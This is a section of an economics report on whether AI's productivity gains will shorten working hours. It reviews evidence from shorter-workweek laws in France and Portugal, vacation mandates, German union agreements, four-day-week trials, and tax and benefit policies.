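Bick, Blandin and their coauthors found no clear industry-level link between AI use and employment in either Europe or the United States. In a Brookings podcast, Bick warned that this result could hide losses among young workers in exposed jobs. A decline concentrated in such a small group would barely change hours per person. For example, if 8 percent of workers were aged 22 to 25, a fifth of them were in the most exposed jobs, and AI had caused the whole 19 percent shortfall in that group's employment, total employment would be about 0.3 percent lower.

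### Do national differences match any prediction yet?

If people took all the time AI saves them as time off, the American working year would shorten by 41 hours and the French one by 15. The gap between the two countries, about 305 hours, would narrow by 26. This would be entirely because Americans use AI more, so it would not be evidence of American attitudes to leisure. To see the effect of institutions, we have to look at what people do with each hour they save.

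The table combines the two into a rough forecast, which again rests on the assumption that each country turns the same share of the gain into time off as it did from 1985 to 2024.

| | Time saved by AI, all workers | Hours saved per worker per year | Share of past gains taken as time off | Expected cut in the working year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.3% | 41 | 8% | 3 hours |
| United Kingdom | 1.8% | 27 | 12% | 3 hours |
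| France | 1.0% | 15 | 19% | 3 hours |

Americans save more time with AI than the French but have taken less of their past productivity gains as leisure, so the forecast is the same for all three countries. The exact match is a coincidence, but it means that similar changes in hours today would not be evidence that institutions have stopped mattering. The forecast change of three hours a year is also too small to detect, because the American working year has already been shrinking by about that much every year since 2000.

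Predictions based on income and substitution effects can be tested only if pay changes, and in Denmark AI users' earnings have changed by less than 2 percent, if at all. At Bick and Fuchs-Schündeln's elasticity of −0.10, even a 2 percent raise would cut an 1,800-hour year by less than four hours. Predictions about taxes, benefits and a European taste for leisure are also untested because pay has changed so little.

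The Danish records are evidence against the sudden 4.6 percent fall in paid hours in Esposito and Zhang's model, at least among AI users and up to the end of 2024. The dip that the model predicts for gradual productivity gains would be too small to detect in these records.

The evidence so far best fits Dasdan's argument that firms competing for customers use productivity gains to produce more. Danish workers mostly move on to other tasks, and output per worker has grown faster in industries that use more AI. The Korean results fit less well. But Dasdan's argument applies to every country without binding limits on hours, so it doesn't explain differences between countries.

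Only Jiang and colleagues' finding on bargaining power bears directly on institutions. It implies that AI should lengthen the workday more in the United States than in countries with strong unions. But the finding is based on differences within the United States, and the data end in 2023.

A better test would compare countries that use AI about equally but set hours differently. Sweden and the United Kingdom are good candidates, since workers in both spend about half as much of their time using AI as Americans do, but Swedish unions are much stronger. If institutions matter, Swedes who save two hours a week with AI should eventually work shorter hours than Britons who save the same.

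## Which policies change hours, and by how much

AI has not shortened paid hours on its own so far, so people may get more time off only if a law or an agreement provides it. Workweek limits and extra holidays affect hours per worker, while taxes and benefits mostly affect how many people work.

### Shortening the legal workweek

When governments shorten the standard week, they usually require employers to keep monthly pay the same. *The Effects of a Shorter Workweek on Employment, Output, and Productivity* (Carry, Montialoux and colleagues, 2026) lists eleven such reforms since 1983, all of which kept pay the same. Each hour of work then costs the employer more. France's move from 39 hours to 35 implied an hourly raise of 11.4 percent (39/35 = 1.114).

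Small firms had two more years to comply, so Carry and colleagues could compare French firms that had 22 to 48 employees in 1997 with firms that had 10 to 18. The rule shortened the average week in the larger firms by two hours relative to the smaller ones. The difference is less than four hours because some larger firms had not switched and some smaller ones had switched early to get a payroll tax cut. The number of jobs did not change. Total hours fell by 6 percent, and value added, which is a firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms, fell by 1 percent.

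The tax cuts explain why no jobs disappeared. Firms with more full-time employees lost more hours, while firms with more low-wage employees got larger tax cuts, so Carry and colleagues could separate the two effects. They estimate that employment would have fallen by 4 percent without the tax cuts. The cuts covered only about 60 percent of the rise in hourly pay but prevented the entire job loss, presumably because they were largest for low-wage workers, whose jobs are most sensitive to cost. Each saved job cost the government 63 percent of a year's gross wage.

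This helps explain why an earlier study by Estevão and Sá found that the 35-hour week left total employment unchanged. They also found that more workers changed jobs, because firms let go of those who had become more expensive.

Lower-skilled workers lost out even with the tax cuts. Firms employed more managers and professionals and fewer other staff. About 30 percent of the fall in value added came out of profits, and the other 70 percent came out of lower-skilled workers' pay. Firms also got about 2 percent more output from the same labor and capital. In the October 2026 version of the paper, Carry and colleagues cite surveys that suggest people worked harder and firms reorganized. Harder work offsets some of the benefit employees got from the extra time off.

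Portugal lowered its weekly limit from 44 hours to 42 in 1997 and to 40 in 1998, without any tax cuts. Asai, Lopes and Tondini (2024), in *Firm-Level Effects of Reductions in Working Hours*, compared firms that had to shorten their week with firms whose employees already worked 40 hours. The affected firms did not make up for the lost hours with overtime, which would have cost at least 50 percent extra. They employed fewer people than they otherwise would have, mostly because they hired less.

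| | France, with tax cuts | France, estimate without tax cuts | Portugal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | no change | −4% | −2% |
| Total hours | −6% | −9.5% | −9% |
| Hourly pay | +4% (full-time employees who stayed) | no figure | +6% |
| Output (value added in France, sales in Portugal) | −1% | −1.6% | −4% |
| Output per hour | +5% | +9% | +4% |

Estimates of the effect on Portuguese jobs depend on which firms economists compare. In an earlier paper with the same title, *Firm-Level Effects of Reductions in Working Hours*, Lopes and Tondini found a small effect on jobs that could be due to chance, and sales held steady or rose. Asai and colleagues also cite Raposo and van Ours, who found that jobs grew faster in the local labor markets that the reform affected most.

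Most studies find no gain in jobs from shorter working hours. *The Employment Effects of Working Time Reductions* (Batut, Garnero and Tondini, 2022) examined five European reforms between 1995 and 2007. Hours fell and hourly pay rose, but employment did not increase. *Employed 40 Hours or Not Employed* (Crépon and Kramarz) estimates that 2 to 4 percent of affected workers lost their jobs because of France's 1982 cut from 40 hours to 39. Losses were largest among minimum-wage workers, because employers could not lower their monthly pay. For Chile's 2005 reform, *Working hours policy reform micro and macro impacts* (2025) reports mostly insignificant effects, with new self-employment making up for lost salaried jobs.

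Shorter weeks can also improve health, which output figures don't measure. Prodromidis, Karlsson and Kühnle (2025), in *Working Hours and Workers' Health*, found that when Sweden cut the week from 55 hours to 48 for some occupations in 1920, deaths among those workers fell by about 15 percent over six years. A cut from 40 hours to 36 would probably do much less for health.

AI could make a shorter week cheaper for employers. If output per hour rises by 11 percent, a firm can cut the week from 40 hours to 36 at the same weekly pay without raising its labor cost per unit of output. Output per hour takes about four years to rise that much if it grows by 2.7 percent a year, and about seven years if it grows by 1.5 percent. In effect, workers give up raises during those years in exchange for the shorter week.

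This works only where AI raises productivity. A nursing home where AI saves little time would pay 11 percent more for each hour of work, and the Portuguese results suggest it would hire fewer people. A shorter week could also speed up automation. Asai and colleagues found larger job losses and larger productivity gains in industries that use a lot of capital, which fits the idea that firms replaced some of the lost labor with machines.

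### Do shorter hours lower GDP?

Studies that compare firms can miss effects on the rest of the economy. If one firm shrinks, its rivals may hire its workers, and people with more free time may spend more. Gomes instead compared whole countries, using the historian Magnus Rasmussen's record of working-time laws and long-run GDP data to study 258 legal reductions in normal hours.

He used two methods. The first, called local projections, estimates a separate equation for each number of years h after a reform. In its simplest form the equation is

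log GDP(t + h) − log GDP(t − 1) = β(h) × reform(t) + controls

where t is the year of the reform and β(h) measures how much more GDP has grown after h years in countries with a reform than in countries without one. The second method, called synthetic control, compares each reforming country with a weighted average of other countries, using weights that make the average track the country's GDP before the reform.

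Ten years after a reform, actual hours were about 2 percent lower, GDP was 2.9 percent higher and GDP per person was 3.4 percent higher than in the comparison.

Governments don't pass these laws at random. If they shorten hours during booms, GDP will be high afterward because of the boom. If they do it during recessions to share out work, the recovery will look like an effect of the law. Gomes therefore looked up the motive for each reform and when discussion of it began. He classified most as unrelated to economic conditions, because they followed events such as independence, the end of communism, European integration or the adoption of international conventions. The results for these reforms were similar.

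But some of these events can themselves affect growth. A country that shortens its working week while joining the European Union also gains access to a larger market. Unless the comparison removes the effect of that access, the estimated effect of the working-time law will include growth that came from trade.

The size of the estimate is another reason for doubt. If hours fell by 2 percent and GDP rose by 2.9 percent, output per hour rose by 5 percent, or 2.5 percent for each 1 percent cut in hours. In France, output per hour rose by less than 1 percent for each 1 percent cut. Many of the 258 reforms shortened much longer weeks than the French reform did, and tired workers may gain more from rest, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

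The GDP effects are also significant only at the 10 percent level, and only many years after a reform. An estimate of 2.9 percent that just reaches that level has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.6 to 6.4 percent. So if the comparison is fair, the results are better evidence that these laws did not seriously damage GDP than that they raised it.

Gomes discloses that he has a stake in the subject. He coordinated the Portuguese government's four-day-week pilot in 2023 and helped coordinate another in the Azores in 2026, both without pay. His stake matters mainly because classifying the reforms requires judgment about why governments passed them. He checked the classifications against historical sources with the help of an AI model and made the final decisions himself. His finding would be more convincing if other researchers classified the reforms independently and got the same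 result.

An average can also hide failures. In 1936, the French government imposed a 40-hour week along with large wage increases. Prices rose while output stagnated, and Cohen-Setton, Hausman and Wieland (2015) find that the 40-hour law contributed to both.

### Vacations and public holidays

The United States could shorten its working year most directly by requiring paid vacation. A legal minimum of 20 days would add about 12.5 days to what Americans get now, or 100 hours for someone who works eight-hour days. That would cut the average working year of 1,796 hours by 5.6 percent and close about a third of the gap with France.

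If annual pay stayed the same, employers' hourly labor cost would rise by 5.9 percent, almost exactly as much as in Portugal. If American employers reacted the same way, the affected firms would employ about 2 percent fewer people. Phasing in the vacation days over three years in place of raises would avoid most of the extra cost, but wages would grow more slowly.

Public holidays have the advantage of giving everyone the same day off. At current rates of use, AI saves American workers about 41 hours a year, so Tabarrok's proposed "AI dividend" could turn all of that time into leisure with five new holidays. But many hourly workers would lose a day's wages on each holiday unless the law required employers to pay them.

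### Time off by agreement

Unions can set shorter hours industry by industry, which works better than a single national limit if AI raises productivity unevenly. Germany tried this from 1985, and actual hours fell almost as much as agreed hours. *The Response of Wages and Actual Hours Worked* (Hunt, 1996) found that for each hour cut from the standard week, hourly pay rose by 2 to 3 percent relative to other industries, enough to keep monthly pay level. Employers bore the cost at first, but workers probably lost out too, since *Has Work-Sharing Worked in Germany* (Hunt, 1999) concluded that the policy may have reduced employment.

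Some Portuguese firms had shortened the week through collective agreements before the law forced the others to. Asai and colleagues found no fall in jobs or sales at these firms, and output per hour rose as much as hourly pay. The negotiations may not have caused these results, because firms that could shorten hours cheaply were more likely to agree to it, and the firms that agreed were already more productive. But this selection is also an argument for agreements, which let firms that would lose most from a shorter week keep their existing hours.

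Some newer German agreements let each worker choose between money and time. In the metal and electrical industry, parents, carers and shift workers can take up to eight extra days off a year, according to IG Metall's *FAQ* (2025). A 2026 agreement called WorkFlex, which IG Metall negotiated for a group of companies, raises the Christmas bonus from 70 to 100 percent of a month's pay. Workers can give up the increase to work one hour less a week for a year, two hours less for six months or four hours less for three months.

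The extra bonus is worth 2.5 percent of annual pay, and one hour is 2.5 percent of a 40-hour week. The employer therefore pays about the same per hour whichever option the worker picks, and the worker gives up a raise in exchange for the time off.

About 59 percent of employees who can choose between more money and more time off choose the time, according to a survey by the Institute for Employment Research (IAB) that IG Metall cites. If the same share of all employees took an hour off a 40-hour week, average hours would fall by about 1.5 percent. The share could be lower in the whole workforce, because parents and carers may be more likely to have this choice. Unions could offer the same choice each time AI raises pay, and people who want more money would not have to work less.

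Coverage by these agreements has fallen to about half of workers in Germany, but some firms without an agreement voluntarily adopt the terms their industry negotiates (Bellmann, Dustmann and Fitzenberger, 2026, *Collective Bargaining in Germany*).

### Four-day-week trials

Employers can also shorten the week without a law or a union. The nonprofit 4 Day Week Global ran a six-month trial in which 33 businesses paid more than 900 workers their full salaries for 80 percent of their usual hours. Schawbel reports that 97 percent of the workers wanted to continue and none of the businesses planned to stop. Revenue rose 8 percent during the trial at the businesses that provided data. Workers reported less burnout, and 13 percent said no amount of money would make them go back to five days.

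If hours really fell by a fifth and revenue rose by 8 percent, revenue per hour rose by 35 percent. No study of a national reform has found a gain nearly that large.

The businesses volunteered, so they were probably the ones that expected a four-day week to work. Among the Portuguese firms, those that had agreed to shorter hours lost no jobs or sales, while those that the law forced to cut hours lost 2 percent of their jobs and 4 percent of their sales. An economist who had studied only the first group would have concluded that a 40-hour week did not reduce jobs or sales.

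The trial's revenue figures have no comparison group either, so they include any growth the businesses would have had anyway. That growth could be large, because the trial took place during the recovery from the pandemic and revenue was 38 percent higher than a year earlier. Workers who want to keep the extra day off have a reason to report good results. A firm that offers a four-day week can also attract better staff from its rivals, an advantage that disappears if every firm does the same.

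Trials are still useful for learning how firms adapt. At Microsoft Japan, managers limited meetings to 30 minutes and five people. But Batut and colleagues, writing for the economics research network CEPR, doubt that voluntary trials can establish how shorter hours affect the economy. The wider evidence is also uneven, as only 45 of the 75 studies in Eurofound's *Working time reduction and its impact on productivity* (2026) include some measure of productivity.

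### Sharing work in a downturn

Portugal's government limited overtime in 1983 to spread existing work among as many people as possible. Work sharing has a poor record as a permanent policy because the higher hourly cost of labor discourages hiring. It makes more sense when demand falls temporarily, because a firm that shortens the week instead of laying people off still has its trained workers when orders recover.

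Many European governments subsidize such temporary cuts through short-time work schemes. In Germany, employers pay only for hours worked, and public unemployment insurance replaces 60 percent of the net pay a worker loses, or 67 percent for parents. Someone who takes home €2,500 a month and works a fifth less loses €500 in pay and gets €300 back. Their income falls by 8 percent, much less than it would if they lost their job.

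*Working hours policy reform micro and macro impacts* describes the results of past cuts in hours as mixed, ranging from small job losses to the large gains during the Great Depression that Fishback and colleagues reported in 2024. This fits the idea that shorter hours save jobs when unemployment is high and demand is low.

Short-time work could give firms time to retrain people if AI suddenly reduced the need for their work. But if the work never came back, the government would be paying people to stay in jobs with no future, so the subsidy would need an end date.

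### Taxes on work and on second earners

Cutting taxes on work mainly raises employment. If France lowered its tax wedge from 59 to 50 percent, workers would keep 50 cents of an extra dollar instead of 41. Birinci and colleagues' elasticities imply that employment would rise by about 6 percent and hours per worker by about 1 percent. The government would pay for this by cutting spending or raising other taxes. AI could make that harder if it shifts income from workers to owners of capital, whom governments tax less.

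Taxing spouses separately is a cheaper way to raise employment. In the earlier example, the husband earns $60,000 and his wife is considering a job that pays $30,000. The job would add $27,200 to their take-home pay if they were taxed separately, 27 percent more than the $21,500 it adds when each spouse is taxed on half their combined income, as in Germany. About 8 percent more women in her position would have jobs if the employment elasticity is 0.32, and 13 percent more if it is 0.54, as Attanasio and his coauthors estimated for women.

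Couples with one earner would lose the most if separate taxation replaced income splitting. In this example, if the wife doesn't work, the couple keeps $54,400 under splitting and $48,000 under separate taxation. If she does work, the reform costs them only about $600. AI strengthens the case for the reform if it raises pay mostly for people who already earn more than their partners, because a husband's raise would no longer increase his wife's tax rate.

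Germany is trying narrower tax breaks. Since January 2026, people past retirement age can earn up to €2,000 a month tax-free, according to *German Working Time Act*, a summary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons. The government also plans to exempt overtime premiums from tax. For a worker who earns €25 an hour, gets a 25 percent overtime premium and is taxed at 40 percent, the exemption would raise take-home pay for an overtime hour by 13 percent, from €18.75 to €21.25. Alesina and colleagues' substitution elasticity of 0.18 implies that someone free to choose their hours would then work about 2 percent more, or just under an extra hour a week.

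In an IAB survey, 45 percent of full-time employees said they would work more overtime for a tax-free bonus, according to Euro Security's *One in three Germans would work ten hours* (2025). People often do less than they say they would, and the tax break would also go to everyone who already works overtime.

### Benefits that shrink as earnings rise

Governments can also make low-paid jobs more attractive by withdrawing benefits more slowly as earnings rise. In Birinci and colleagues' formula for single Americans, a $20,000 job makes a person only $6,200 better off than not working. If the government withdrew benefits half as fast, the gain would be $10,900. If AI then pushed that job's pay down to $16,000, the gain would be $8,300, still more than the current $6,200.

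The government would pay the extra $4,700 to everyone who already has such a job, not only to the people it persuades to take one. Someone earning $40,000 would get $3,800 more and could afford to work a little less. Employment might not rise much, because people who gained or lost Medicaid changed their behavior far less than the formula predicts.

Cutting benefits for people without jobs would increase the gain from work without costing the government anything, but it would leave people who can't find a job with less money. If AI reduces the number of low-paid jobs, more people would be in that position.

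### Shorter weeks in some countries, longer days in others

Several countries with long hours are shortening them. Carry and colleagues list cuts in the legal working week from 48 hours to 42 in Colombia in 2021, from 45 to 40 in Chile in 2023 and from 48 to 40 in Mexico in 2026. In 2025 Spain rejected a proposal to shorten the week without compensating employers for the cost.

In February 2025, Brazilian legislators introduced a constitutional amendment to end the "6x1" schedule of six working days and one day off. In December 2025, the lawmaker reviewing the proposal recommended a weekly limit of 40 hours, according to congressional news items cited in *Jornada de trabalho, produtividade e informalidade* (2026). Carry and colleagues still listed the reform as pending in July 2026.

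Rangel (2026), in *Quanto de produtividade precisamos para reduzir a jornada de trabalho*, calculates that if Brazil reduced the formal workweek from 44 hours to 36, productivity would have to rise by about 8.5 percent to keep GDP unchanged. In France, productivity rose by 2 percent when total hours fell by 6 percent. At the same ratio, an 18 percent cut in Brazil would raise productivity by about 6 percent, less than the 8.5 percent needed, though nobody knows whether the gains keep growing with larger cuts.

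The Scottish government shortened its employees' working week to 35 hours in October 2024 without cutting their pay, according to *The 35-hour week was never about productivity*, an article by the Scottish think tank Common Weal.

The best-known predictions of an AI-driven short week come from business leaders. Schawbel mentions Jamie Dimon, who expects a week of three and a half or four days within a few decades, and Bill Gates, who has raised the idea of a two-day week. These forecasts don't include a policy for shortening the week. Baker's proposals for guaranteed vacation and earlier overtime pay are more useful because they would require employers to act.

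Germany is moving toward more flexible and possibly longer hours. The governing parties agreed to replace the eight-hour daily limit with a weekly one, and the Bundesrat (2026), which represents the German states, asked the government to consider this for all firms and employees. The labor ministry's draft is more cautious. It would let unions and employers agree on a weekly limit instead of a daily one, and would let employers and employee representatives within a firm do the same under certain conditions. A headline in Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Entwurf* (2026) described this as tying the weekly limit to collective agreements. Employers and the conservative CDU reacted angrily in June 2026, while the Left party thought the draft went much too far, according to ntv's *Arbeitgeber und CDU hauen Bärbel Bas Gesetzentwurf um die Ohren* (2026).

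The change would mostly affect when people work. *Scope for more flexible daily working hours and shorter rest periods* (Hammermann and Stettes, 2025) points out that contracts and collective agreements would still set the length of the week. Longer days could help people who want a four-day week, since four days of nine and a half hours come to 38 hours. In the IAB survey, 34 percent of employees were willing to work more than ten hours on some days, but 73 percent opposed having no limit on daily hours.

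Chancellor Friedrich Merz has complained that Germans work too little. Bernd Fitzenberger, the director of the IAB, replied that more Germans have jobs than ever and that total hours are at a record, according to osna.fm. Both can be right, because the average German worker works relatively few hours a year, but a large share of Germans work.

Fitzenberger also warned against abolishing the right to part-time work, and evidence from France supports him. In 2014 France set a minimum week of 24 hours for new jobs. Carry (2026) found that this reduced employment by 1.4 percent, mostly among women, and total hours by 0.5 percent. People with jobs worked longer on average, but not enough to offset the fall in employment.

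Lengthening the work week without raising monthly pay makes each hour of labor cheaper for employers, the reverse of the French reform. Several German companies lengthened their standard hours in the early 2000s to reduce labor costs, according to IZA World of Labor's *Employment effects of longer working hours*. The effect on jobs depends on how much extra work firms then want done.

Governments also change these rules after passing them. France gradually removed much of the legislation behind its 35-hour week, according to Askenazy's *Working time regulation in France from 1996 to 2012*. The legal week is still 35 hours, but employers can now exceed it more easily.

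### When more time off and more jobs conflict

Policies that turn AI's gains into time off reduce hours per person, while policies that raise employment increase them, but a country can pursue both. Suppose the United States adopted the 20-day vacation minimum and also raised its employment rate from 72 to 78 percent. Each worker would work 100 fewer hours a year, but hours per person would rise by about 2 percent because more people would have jobs. This is roughly how Sweden combines long vacations with high total hours.

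The two goals conflict when a shorter week makes low-paid workers too expensive to employ. Managers and professionals probably gain most from AI, and their employers can afford to give them a four-day week at full pay. A cleaner's output per hour may hardly change, so a law giving cleaners a four-day week at full pay would raise their hourly cost by 25 percent. Many of them would lose their jobs or never get one unless the government subsidized their employers, and taxpayers would then have to cover most of the cost, as in France.

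Shorter hours also reduce the tax revenue that pays for such subsidies. This is one reason Jarosch and colleagues' case for a 37-hour week in Germany depends on workers producing more per hour. If AI also shifts income toward capital, labor taxes will raise even less, and taxes on capital income may not make up the difference if the capital's owners live abroad.

Tax breaks for overtime conflict more directly with shorter hours. A government that cuts the legal week and then exempts overtime from tax encourages people to work the hours it has just cut. Separate taxation of couples and slower withdrawal of benefits don't have this problem, because they mostly bring in people who would otherwise have no job. But a woman who takes a job because of these policies has less free time, and so does her family if nobody else takes over her work at home.
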